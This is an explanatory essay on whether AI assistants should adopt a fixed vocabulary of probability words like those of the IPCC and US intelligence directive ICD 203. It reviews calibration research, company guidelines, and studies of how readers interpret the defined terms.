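# Should AI assistants use a fixed, standardized vocabulary for uncertainty?

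## What is a fixed uncertainty lexicon?

A fixed uncertainty lexicon is a closed list of words and phrases for probability, such as "likely" or "almost certain", each tied to a published range of numbers. These words and phrases are called verbal probabilities, and the range assigned to each is its band. Writers who use a lexicon have less freedom in how they phrase uncertainty, but their readers can look up what "likely" means. The scientists who write the main international climate assessments use such a lexicon, as do American intelligence analysts. Some people now propose that AI assistants do the same.

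### The Yugoslav estimate

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate concluding that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

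The Board's answers shook Kent more. Readers will sometimes misread an estimate, but here the people who had agreed on the sentence disagreed about how likely an attack was: one thought it improbable, another thought it probable, and both could accept the wording. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the Board had only seemed to agree for five months.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to draw up a chart. They began by attaching odds to eleven expressions, then saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. Their second chart started from the numbers and had five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take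 5. Kent wanted to keep "possible" outside these steps, for important things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted it never to carry a modifier, which rules out "serious possibility".

This was most of a lexicon, but the chart has gaps (nothing covers 15%), and in a note to readers Kent explains "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", as a chance of about one in four, where the chart centres on 30%. "We believe" and "we doubt" also came into use although they weren't on the list, partly because no drafter could tell the head of the CIA that his handwritten revision wasn't allowed. Kent conceded that holding writers to only the chart's words would have put intolerable restraints on their prose, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary long before he wrote the essay. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", had opposed it on principle.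 They thought that a writer on speculative matters could hope to convey only a general sense, and that plenty of readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted that this last point was true, and deplored it. David Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

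A lexicon in the full sense makes definitions like those in Kent's chart public and binding. If the agencies had published the bands, the chairman could have looked up the phrase himself. If they had also required the Board to use the words as defined, the member who meant 20% and the member who meant 80% could not both have signed, and they would have had to discuss the disagreement that "serious possibility" let them avoid. A closed list keeps writers from returning to the old phrase. These rules make clear what an estimate was without making it more accurate.

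### Two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has authors who work in many fields and languages. In a report on a July 2010 meeting of its working groups, the IPCC (2010) explained that guidance was needed because common terms imply different things in different disciplines and languages. The meeting produced the scale in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's practice, the IPCC first tried to set a standard for the Third Assessment Report, but only two of the three working groups adopted it, and in the Fourth each group could choose among several approaches. The Fifth and Sixth both used the 2010 note.

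| IPCC term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The asterisks mark three additional terms, which authors may use "when appropriate". Mastrandrea and colleagues treat the edges of the bands as fuzzy, so authors can still call a 65% probability "likely". They also prefer that authors with enough information give a probability distribution or a numerical range, such as 90–95%, instead of one of these terms.

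American intelligence analysts must use the other scale. It is set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive remains on ODNI's list of *Intelligence Community Directives*. Under it, a product that expresses likelihood "must use one of the following sets of terms".

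| Band | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one set. A product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

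The two tables share several words but are built differently. The intelligence bands meet end to end, while most of the IPCC's bands nest, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". If an author is 92% confident in a claim, the IPCC's "very likely", "likely" and "more likely than not" are all true of it. An IPCC author who chooses "likely" is using the term correctly but leaving out information, contrary to the note's advice to choose the language that conveys the most. For an intelligence analyst, only the band labeled "very likely" or "highly probable" contains 92%, and "likely" would be wrong because it stops at 80%.

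At 92%, the best phrase is the same on both scales. At 85%, the analyst must write "very likely", but the climate scientist can claim at most "likely". At 60%, the analyst writes "likely", but the climate scientist can claim at most "more likely than not".

Readers can also draw different conclusions from the two scales. In an IPCC report, "likely" strictly excludes only probabilities below about 66%. A reader may well guess that the writers would have chosen "very likely" if they could, and so place the figure between 66% and 90%, but the definition does not support that guess. When an intelligence analyst writes "likely", the definition excludes 92%. The difference also matters to anyone who later checks the record. If 92% of the claims a group called "likely" came true, the group used the word correctly by the IPCC's definition but was underconfident by the intelligence definition. A nested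 scale is more lenient towards timid writers than an adjoining one, because they can describe every claim with a better than even chance as "more likely than not" and still be using the phrase correctly.

The intelligence bands share end points, so a claim at exactly 80% fits two terms. They run from 1% to 99%, with no term for certainty. The IPCC bands run from 0 to 100%, and Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

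### Likelihood and confidence ratings

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a distant election might also give the incumbent a 50% chance. The likelihood is the same, but the grounds for it are very different, so both institutions grade the grounds separately with a confidence rating.

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence ratings, from "very low" to "very high". The confidence scale has no percentages, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". They tell authors to assign a likelihood only where confidence is high or very high, in which case authors need not state the confidence rating. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Kent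 used "possible", without a modifier, for that purpose.

ODNI bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A confidence level, such as "high confidence", refers to the basis for the judgement. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" therefore breaks the rule. Confidence and likelihood are hard to keep separate, and Scott Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), notes criticism that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales remain unclear.

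### What "probably" means from a machine

Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who makes two hedged statements about an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph. The officer says it is "almost certainly a military airfield", which is already true or false, though the officer can't be sure which. The officer also says the other country will "probably" lengthen the runways, which may depend on a decision nobody has made yet. Kent used one scale of odds for both statements because in each case the number is the officer's own probability that the statement is true.

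For a language model, the kind of program behind an AI assistant, the two cases are harder to merge. If a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow, "probably" ought to describe the weather. If the user asks who produced the film *No Clue*, "probably Carl Bessai" cannot describe anything uncertain in the world, since the credits are fixed. It describes how firmly the model favours its own answer. Sometimes the trouble lies in the question instead. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use the example of a film's release date, which depends on the premiere the user means, so that the useful hedge begins with "if you mean". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conclude that a single confidence score is not enough to choose the right wording. (The technical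 names are of little help here. The 2024 paper calls ambiguity in the question "epistemic" and missing knowledge "aleatoric"; the 2026 paper has them the other way round, which is the usual way.)

Researchers call the strength with which a model favours its own answer its intrinsic confidence, and they usually estimate it by repetition. They take an answer A, put the same question to the model k more times, and have a second model judge how many of the new answers contradict A. Then:

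intrinsic confidence in A = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ k)

Yona and colleagues (2024) set k at 20, so if five of the twenty answers contradict the first, the intrinsic confidence is 0.75. They count contradictions because a stricter test of equivalence would treat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as different answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) describe this estimate, which is made from outside the model, as an offline diagnostic to use when studying a model rather than to run each time a user asks something.

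Against this they set decisiveness, which is how certain the statement sounds: the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give the claim on the wording alone. A hedge such as "I think" lowers it. The score for a whole response compares the two, claim by claim:

faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence

Suppose a response makes two claims that the model repeats every time, so its intrinsic confidence in each is 1. It states the first flatly (decisiveness 1) and hedges the second (decisiveness 0.5). The gaps between confidence and decisiveness are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so the unnecessary hedge lowers the response's score from 1 to 0.75. A model has faithful calibration when its wording matches its intrinsic confidence. Factual calibration, the older idea, compares stated confidence with accuracy, so 70% of the claims a model states at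 70% should be correct.

A model's wording can be faithful to its intrinsic confidence without being calibrated against the facts. Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, answers 1931, and gives the same answer in all twenty repetitions. Its intrinsic confidence is 1, so stating the date flatly is perfectly faithful, but the bridge opened in 1932. One error doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, because factual calibration is a property of many answers taken together. But if a quarter of its flat, repeatable answers are wrong, then its certain-sounding claims are correct only 75% of the time, and it is badly miscalibrated even though its wording is faithful. Yona and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will fix them.

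Yona and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons to aim for faithfulness instead of factual calibration. First, a model might absorb falsehoods from conspiracy forums and repeat them without wavering. Factual calibration would require it to hedge those claims heavily, which would misrepresent its actual confidence. Second, they doubted that models can tell their true answers from their false ones in the cases that matter most. A model that can't do this can only be factually calibrated by hedging every answer equally. If it attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

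Because of how intrinsic confidence is calculated, an assistant can be marked down as too timid for passing on a sensible forecast. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and all twenty repetitions read "it will probably rain tomorrow". None contradicts the others, so the intrinsic confidence is 1, even though "probably" is appropriate. The 2024 experiments avoid this problem by using factual questions with a single correct answer, but people also ask assistants about uncertain events.

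A lexicon fixes which numbers "likely" stands for, but whoever builds the assistant still has to choose which probability to put into words. In the bridge example, repetition gives 100% and the model's record on such answers gives 75%. On the IPCC scale, these are "virtually certain" and "likely".

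## What is proposed for AI assistants, and on what grounds?

The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies each publish a table of uncertainty terms and require their own writers to use it. For an AI assistant, someone first has to decide whether to put the table in a public document, the model's training, or the instructions for a single conversation. There could also be several tables, one for each subject.

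| Version | Who keeps the table | Who can look up what "likely" means |
|---|---|---|
| Public table | The company that makes the assistant | Anyone |
| Training table | The company, in private | Only the company |
| Prompt table | Whoever writes the instructions for a conversation or product | The writer, and anyone the writer shows |
| Tables by field | A company or profession, one for each subject | Anyone who knows which table applies |

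### Who proposes what

The public table is the full equivalent of what the IPCC does, and few people have argued for it in print. The closest detailed argument concerns human writers. Some people in AI safety want their colleagues to use the IPCC's terms when writing for the public. They reason that specialists who disagree can use numbers and that opponents arguing in bad faith don't care about the numbers, but that many lay readers are honestly confused and would be helped by a consistent use of "likely". They choose the IPCC's terms because these have survived long use in a bitter public controversy, and because a second field is more likely to agree on an existing scale than on a new one.

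The proposal is modest because it treats a numerical range as often better than any word and exempts informal writing. Only part of it applies to assistants. Their users are mostly lay readers, which strengthens the case for a standardized vocabulary, but most use is informal, so the exemption would cover much of what assistants write.

A company could train an assistant to use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty without telling anyone. Researchers have already fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen examples) with a table that pairs hedges with levels of confidence. Such a table would fit among the narrower guidelines that Anthropic uses alongside its public document on the behaviour of its assistant, Claude. Anthropic uses some of these guidelines mainly in training and "without broad publication", but gives no sign that any of them defines probability words. If a company didn't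 disclose its table, users could learn what the assistant meant by "likely" only by noticing how often the things it called likely happened.

People already use one version of the proposal, the prompt table. In March 2026 Joohn Choe released a free system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first question. It is based on Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which contains the analysts' scale. The prompt tells the model to work as a senior intelligence analyst and follow the directive's nine standards for analysis, including its rules on the language of uncertainty. It also tells the model to rank search results above what it remembers and to work out how old its data are.

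*Joohn Choe's ICD 203 Prompt as the Only Published Analytical Rigor Framework* (2026) is a third-party check of the claim that no comparable framework had been published. It finds the prompt complete and usable but the claim overstated, rating it "Unlikely / Improbable (20-45%)" with medium confidence. The rating uses a probability band from ICD 203, gives a term from each of the directive's two sets, and includes the numbers for readers who don't know the table.

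Anyone who pastes in a table for their own use has presumably read it and knows the bands. When a business puts the table into the system prompt of a product, the people using that product may not know them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, points out that users may not know such instructions exist. They would see "likely" and have no reason to think it meant no more than 80%.

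In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how anyone could verify that a language model complies with ICD 203 when it writes intelligence summaries. They ask about objectivity, independence from politics and traceability to sources, but not about the probability terms. They worry that models invent sources and that identical inputs can produce different outputs. The second problem also affects probability words. If the same evidence produces "likely" in one run and "very likely" in the next, readers can look up both terms in the directive's table but still not know which to believe.

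Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already have their own tables of uncertainty terms. An assistant that summarises an IPCC report for one user and an intelligence estimate for the next will pass on both meanings of "likely" unless it translates. A single house table modelled on the intelligence one in ICD 203 would require it to translate, but no single intelligence term correctly translates the IPCC's "likely", which overlaps three of the intelligence bands and extends past the last of them. Keeping both tables avoids this problem, but then the user has to know which one applies, in a conversation that may move from sea level to sanctions within two questions.

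### What the companies ask of their assistants now

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to prescribing a vocabulary. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec requires the assistant to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The duty grows with the doubt and with the harm a wrong answer could cause. The wording should be natural and conversational, without percentages or confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them. OpenAI suggests "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong". Where the reason for the doubt matters, the assistant can name it, as in "If my sources are correct".

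OpenAI doesn't assign probability ranges to these phrases. A "decent likelihood of being wrong" could be 20% or 60%, and OpenAI doesn't rank "I think" against "It might be". The rule is also a guideline, the weakest rank of instruction in the Model Spec, so even the context of a conversation can override it. OpenAI's rules therefore already permit the version of the proposal in which a prompt sets the vocabulary, and a user who asks for ICD 203 terms should get them.

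OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One of its examples uses MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so the assistant should simply give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" to the correct hash is a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants the assistant to admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

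This ranking pulls against a fixed lexicon in a way that a little arithmetic brings out. OpenAI gives only the order, but suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the assistant's answer has probability *p* of being right. On average:

- a flat statement earns 4*p*
- a hedged answer earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*
- no answer earns 2

A flat statement scores best when the chance of being right is above 50%, and giving no answer scores best below that, so hedging is never the best choice. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of earning nothing, hedging becomes the best choice between 50% and about 83%. If it loses 16 points, that range extends to about 94%.

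An assistant that follows this reasoning would state an answer it is 90% sure of without hedging when little depends on it, but would hedge an equally likely answer when an error could hurt somebody. That seems sensible, and it is consistent with OpenAI's instruction to be more explicit when the stakes are high. But a hedge then reflects the stakes as well as the probability. Under a lexicon, 90% is "very likely" whether the question is about a pub quiz or a drug interaction, and users have to weigh the stakes themselves.

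OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The description of the changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* includes clearer handling of false premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, but does not mention probability words.

Anthropic prescribes even less. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its assistant, lists being "calibrated" as a component of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The second requirement is close to faithful calibration, while the first leans towards factual calibration. The account of honesty contains no list of words for uncertainty. Anthropic does warn against needless caveats, and it counts deliberately noncommittal answers, given to avoid controversy, as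 a breach of honesty. Kent's "serious possibility" would be a borderline breach, because his colleagues don't seem to have known that they were being vague.

### The case for a fixed lexicon

An institution that adopts a lexicon has to get each author or analyst to learn the scale, and some resist it. A company that trains one model could, in principle, change the wording that millions of users see. Anthropic remarks that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, and concludes that Claude should be careful about nudging them towards its own views. That reach is also a reason to care how Claude uses "probably". When a thousand human advisers use the word loosely, some mean 55% and some mean 90%, so their errors partly offset one another. But if one assistant says "probably" to mean 55% and its users take it to mean 75%, they all end up too confident.

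This argument assumes that a model is one speaker, using a word the same way across subjects and repeated runs. That can be tested, and the 55th Wing's complaint about identical inputs is a reason to doubt it.

Another argument is that regular users of an assistant might learn the scale through practice, without studying a table. They could meet "very likely" several times a day, whereas a member of the public might meet the IPCC's terms once in several years, when a new assessment makes the news. Practice would work best when users find out what happened, as they do when told that a train will "very likely" be on time, but not when told that a Roman emperor "very likely" died of malaria. An experiment could test whether ordinary use teaches people the scale by following new users for some months and asking them at intervals what the words mean.

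Supporters can also point out that when a word has a defined meaning, others can show that an assistant has misused it. Suppose an auditor collects 200 claims that an assistant called "likely" under the ICD 203 table, where the word means 55–80%, and 84 of them (42%) prove true. With 200 claims, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation and the assistant is overconfident. If the auditor had only 20 claims and 8 proved true, the standard error would be about 11 points and the auditor could conclude much less. An assistant can produce 200 checkable claims in an afternoon. The auditor can't test "I think" this way, because no percentage of true claims would show that the assistant had misused it.

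A model can pass the test even if it mislabels every claim. Suppose half of the claims it labels "likely" are ones it should be sure of, and the other half have a 30% chance of being true. Then 65% of them will prove true, which is in the middle of the band, although every label was wrong. An auditor would have to break the claims down by subject or difficulty to catch this. The claims that anyone can check, mostly questions with known answers, also may not resemble the ones users most need help with, and how far they differ is a factual question.

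The makers of assistants accept the general form of the audit argument. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and that published rules make changes explicit. Both points apply only to a public table, not to one that the company keeps private for training.

Even better models would need to be given the probability band for a word like "likely", because the band is a convention, like the side of the road on which people drive. A model cannot work out from first principles whether "likely" stops at 80% or at 100%, since neither is correct until somebody chooses. Other rules do become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and it says its current models learn to do so without the advice.

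The last argument is for a table that several companies share. Someone who moved between assistants would then have only one scale to learn, and could compare their answers. If one assistant called a merger "likely" and another called it "unlikely", the user would know that they disagreed about the merger, and weren't just using the words differently. The companies could legally copy each other's wording, since OpenAI has dedicated the Model Spec to the public domain, and The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic published its constitution under the same kind of licence. It is harder to say whether competitors would agree on a table. The intelligence agencies have a common authority over them, and they still ended up with two sets of terms for the same seven bands.

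### The case against

A company might reject a fixed list of uncertainty terms because of how following it could affect the model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic replaced an earlier constitution, which was essentially a list of principles, with a document that explains its reasons. Anthropic wanted models that could apply broad principles to new situations. Its example of a rule that can backfire is always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model trained on this rule might come to care more about ticking boxes than about the person it is talking to. A similar worry about a fixed vocabulary is that the model would learn to attach a term to a claim and stop there. OpenAI is friendlier to explicit rules, but its 2026 account lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that rules alone will not capture.

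Testing is needed to show how much a narrow rule about wording affects a model's general conduct. The parallel with the rule about professional help is also inexact, because that rule dictates what advice to give, while a rule about the word "likely" dictates only how to word an estimate the model has already made.

A fixed vocabulary could also make an assistant sound unnatural. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant, a version of its chat model, had fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", both of which it thought interrupted conversation. It credited user feedback for the changes. An assistant that answered everyday questions in the vocabulary of an intelligence estimate would be going the other way, and people might stop using it.

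ODNI's rule applies to products that express likelihood, but it doesn't require analysts to give a probability in every sentence. A similar rule would let an assistant leave out the odds. This matters in a case Anthropic describes, where a person facing a difficult diagnosis may want to talk it through without hearing how likely a treatment is to work.

Even the lighter rule, if its list of terms is closed, would rule out "I think", "I believe" and "It might be", which OpenAI recommends and which sound most like a person talking. Sometimes the user needs something other than a probability term. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, and approves of a reply that delivers the poem and suggests double-checking the count. "It is likely that every line complies" would give the user less to act on. Experiments can measure how much users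 dislike defined terms, but not how much awkwardness is worth accepting for a clearer meaning.

Critics can also object that a probability band makes an estimate look more precise than it is. The check on Choe's prompt, for example, gives a 20–45% probability that no other such prompt exists, but nobody keeps a register of published prompts, and it is hard to see why 35% would be a better figure than 15%. A friend could have made the same point without numbers by saying "I doubt it's the only one." If "likely" officially means 55–80%, then using the word quantifies uncertainty, which OpenAI tells its assistant not to do by default.

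The defence of wide bands is that the estimates are rough. OpenAI's rule for quantities follows the same reasoning. When asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, its assistant may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127". Bands work only if the model's estimates fall inside the right ones most of the time, which researchers can measure. They also don't show whether an estimate has any evidence behind it. That is the purpose of the confidence ratings, so an assistant that adopted only the probability words would be using half of the system.

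The opposite complaint applies at the ends of the scale, where the bands look too coarse. Supporters of having AI safety researchers use the IPCC's terms call this the best argument against their own proposal, because "virtually certain" covers both 99% and 99.99%. The chance of error is one in a hundred at 99% and one in ten thousand at 99.99%, and that difference may matter most to someone asking whether two medicines are safe together. A lexicon could add more terms at the extremes or switch to numbers there, as the proposal's supporters suggest.

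The objection most specific to assistants, as opposed to reports, is that these words already have ordinary meanings, and an assistant has to answer questions that use them. Suppose a tenant asks, "Is it likely that I'll get my deposit back?" and the assistant puts the chance at 85%. In ordinary English the answer is yes. Under ICD 203, "likely" ends at 80%, so the assistant has to avoid the tenant's word or reply that it is not likely but very likely, which follows the standard but would sound absurd in conversation. The IPCC's bands are nested, so 85% still counts as "likely" and the assistant could say yes, though that answer would be less informative.

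A company could avoid the clash between a word's everyday meaning and its standardized one by inventing labels that have no everyday meaning, such as grades from 1 to 7. Users would know they had to look these up, whereas they may never suspect that a familiar word like "likely" is defined in a table. Whether that matters depends on how far the probability they already associate with "likely" is from the one in the table, which anyone can find out by asking them.

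## Do readers understand the defined words as defined?

In 2007 the IPCC reported that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent, a phrase it defined as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people what probability they thought the IPCC meant in sentences like that one.

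### The climate sentences

The volunteers answered a notice in a campus newsletter at the University of Illinois, and 60% of them were students. They first filled in questionnaires about their own views on the environment and climate change. Each then read 13 sentences from the report, a few of which the researchers had reworded to balance the terms. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one. For each sentence, the volunteers were asked to estimate the probability the authors intended, rather than give their own, and the lowest and highest figures the authors could have meant.

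A control group saw only the sentences. A table group also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a range of numbers next to the term in each sentence. One saw the IPCC's ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges within them.

Among people whose sentences contained no numbers (the control and table groups together), the median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, slightly below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. A quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. The median for "likely" was 67%, just inside the IPCC's range. The median for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%.

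Psychologists call answers like these regressive because they fall back towards the middle of the scale. The scale itself may cause part of this, since a reader who is unsure about a term that means 95% has 95 points of room to err downwards and only 5 to err upwards. But that should distort an average much more than a median, and the medians also moved towards the middle. These misreadings make a climate report's firmest findings sound less firm than the authors intended.

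The confusion at the bottom of the scale may come partly from the researchers' rewording. To get enough sentences with negative terms, they reversed some positive ones, so the volunteers had to work out what it meant to say it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent. Anyone who loses track of the two negatives will answer near the wrong end of the scale. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

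The table helped only a little. The researchers checked whether each person's whole range for a term, from lowest to highest, lay inside the IPCC's band. For "very likely", 6% of the table group and 3% of the control group met this test. Across the four main terms, the figures were 13.5% and 6.1%. The test is strict, since a reader who thinks "very likely" covers 85% to 99% fails it by five points, and most answers were partly right in this way. But people who could consult the table also put the terms in the wrong order almost as often as people who couldn't, an average of 1.7 times each compared with 1.8.

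Putting the numerical range next to the word had a larger effect. The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's band dropped from 53% to 41%, and the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%. It's odd that the median was still 17% when the range beside the word ended at 10% or lower.

### Twenty-four countries

A few hundred people around one American university may not be typical, so Budescu and other collaborators ran a shorter version of the survey abroad, in 24 countries and 17 languages, and collected almost 11,000 usable responses. Everyone read eight sentences, two for each of the four main terms. Half had access to the IPCC's table, and half saw the range beside the term in every sentence. Budescu (2016) summarised the survey in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, for an IPCC meeting in Oslo on communicating its findings.

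In every sample, readers took the statements to be closer to 50% than the authors intended. When readers had the table, 27% of their estimates fell inside the IPCC's bands, compared with 40% when the sentence included the range. The gain was largest at the extremes, rising from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". Readers of different languages also gave more similar answers when they saw the numbers.

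A score of 27% is low. Someone who answered each question with a random number between 0 and 100 would land in the "likely" band 34% of the time and the "very likely" band 10% of the time, and would average about 22% over the four terms. Readers generally put "likely" above "unlikely", so they weren't guessing at random. But their answers were too close to the middle, and the bands at the ends of the scale are only ten points wide.

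Even when the numerical ranges were in plain sight, 60% of estimates still fell outside them. Budescu told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma, 2014) that people may be unable to suppress their own views about an event, even when asked what somebody else meant. The survey gives this some support, because people's readings of the terms varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Confusion over the IPCC's nested bands can't be the cause, because a reader who wrongly thinks that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, will still give a figure within the IPCC's band.

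Budescu has urged the IPCC to print a numerical range every time it uses one of its terms. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the panel then put the numbers in a footnote to its summary for policymakers and a box in the technical report. Shreekant Gupta, an Indian IPCC author, told Verma and colleagues that the panel should consider the findings carefully, but N. H. Ravindranath, another Indian IPCC author, saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of the latest summary and none had "raised any serious objection". Their silence is weak evidence that they understood the summary. Sherman Kent's colleagues raised no objection to "serious possibility" either, even though they had meant anything from 20% to 80% by it.

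### The intelligence terms

The IPCC's bands are unusual because they are nested and those at the ends of the scale are narrow. The American intelligence scale in ICD 203 has bands that meet end to end, so testing it shows whether the problem is limited to the climate reports. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this scale in *Verbal probabilities*, recruiting 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. ODNI, which issued the directive, funded the study through its research agency.

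The participants read eight statements from published US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. Each of the four main terms appeared twice. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the word alone, with a link to the full table, with its range shown when they hovered a mouse over it, or with its range in brackets after it. Like the Illinois volunteers, participants gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of what the authors meant.

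The main measure compares the reader's range with the official one:

overlap = length of the stretch the two ranges share ÷ length of the stretch they cover between them

Suppose a reader thinks "likely" means 60–90%, but the directive defines it as 55–80%. The ranges share 20 points and together cover 35, so the overlap is 57%. If the two ranges don't touch, the score is negative. The measure penalizes readers who give narrow ranges. An answer of 60–70% is entirely inside the directive's range but scores only 40%. Scoring the same answers without that penalty raises agreement in every format and doesn't change the effect of format.

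| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| A mouse-over note | 40% | 65% |
| The range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference, perhaps because many readers didn't use the other aids. Of the 230 people given a link to the table, 109 (47%) opened it, and they did so for about two of the eight statements, so the group as a whole consulted it for roughly one statement in eight. Wintle and colleagues report the same rate for the link in Budescu's multi-country survey. Readers used the mouse-over note more often, but they needed prompting. Only 4 of 12 people in a small pilot noticed it, so the researchers added instructions. Even then, only 46% of those who answered the question about the note said they had used it.

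People who used the aids did somewhat better, with an average overlap of 44% for the table and 49% for the note. Some of the difference may be because careful readers are more likely both to click and to answer well. People who scored higher on a short numeracy test also agreed more with the official bands. Readers who used an aid still fell well short of those who saw the numbers every time, which isn't surprising, since many of them used it for only some of the statements.

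The Melbourne team also cites an earlier American survey by Budescu's group, in which the table did not help. In that survey, 21% of best estimates matched the IPCC's bands with the words alone, 19% with the table and 30% with numbers in the sentence.

With no help, 59% understood the intelligence terms, far more than that 21%. The intelligence bands are closer to what people already mean by the words. Luck doesn't explain the gap, since a random answer would land in the right intelligence band about 20% of the time, slightly less often than with the IPCC's. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85%, for example, is right under ICD 203 but wrong under the IPCC's table.

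I would be a mistake to credit the bands with the whole gap, though.

The average estimate for "likely" was 54% in the American survey and 73% in the Melbourne one. For "unlikely", the averages were 44% and 29%. The Melbourne participants had signed up in advance to hear about a research project, so they may have been more comfortable with probabilities than the American respondents. The surveys also covered different subjects, and the American respondents' answers varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

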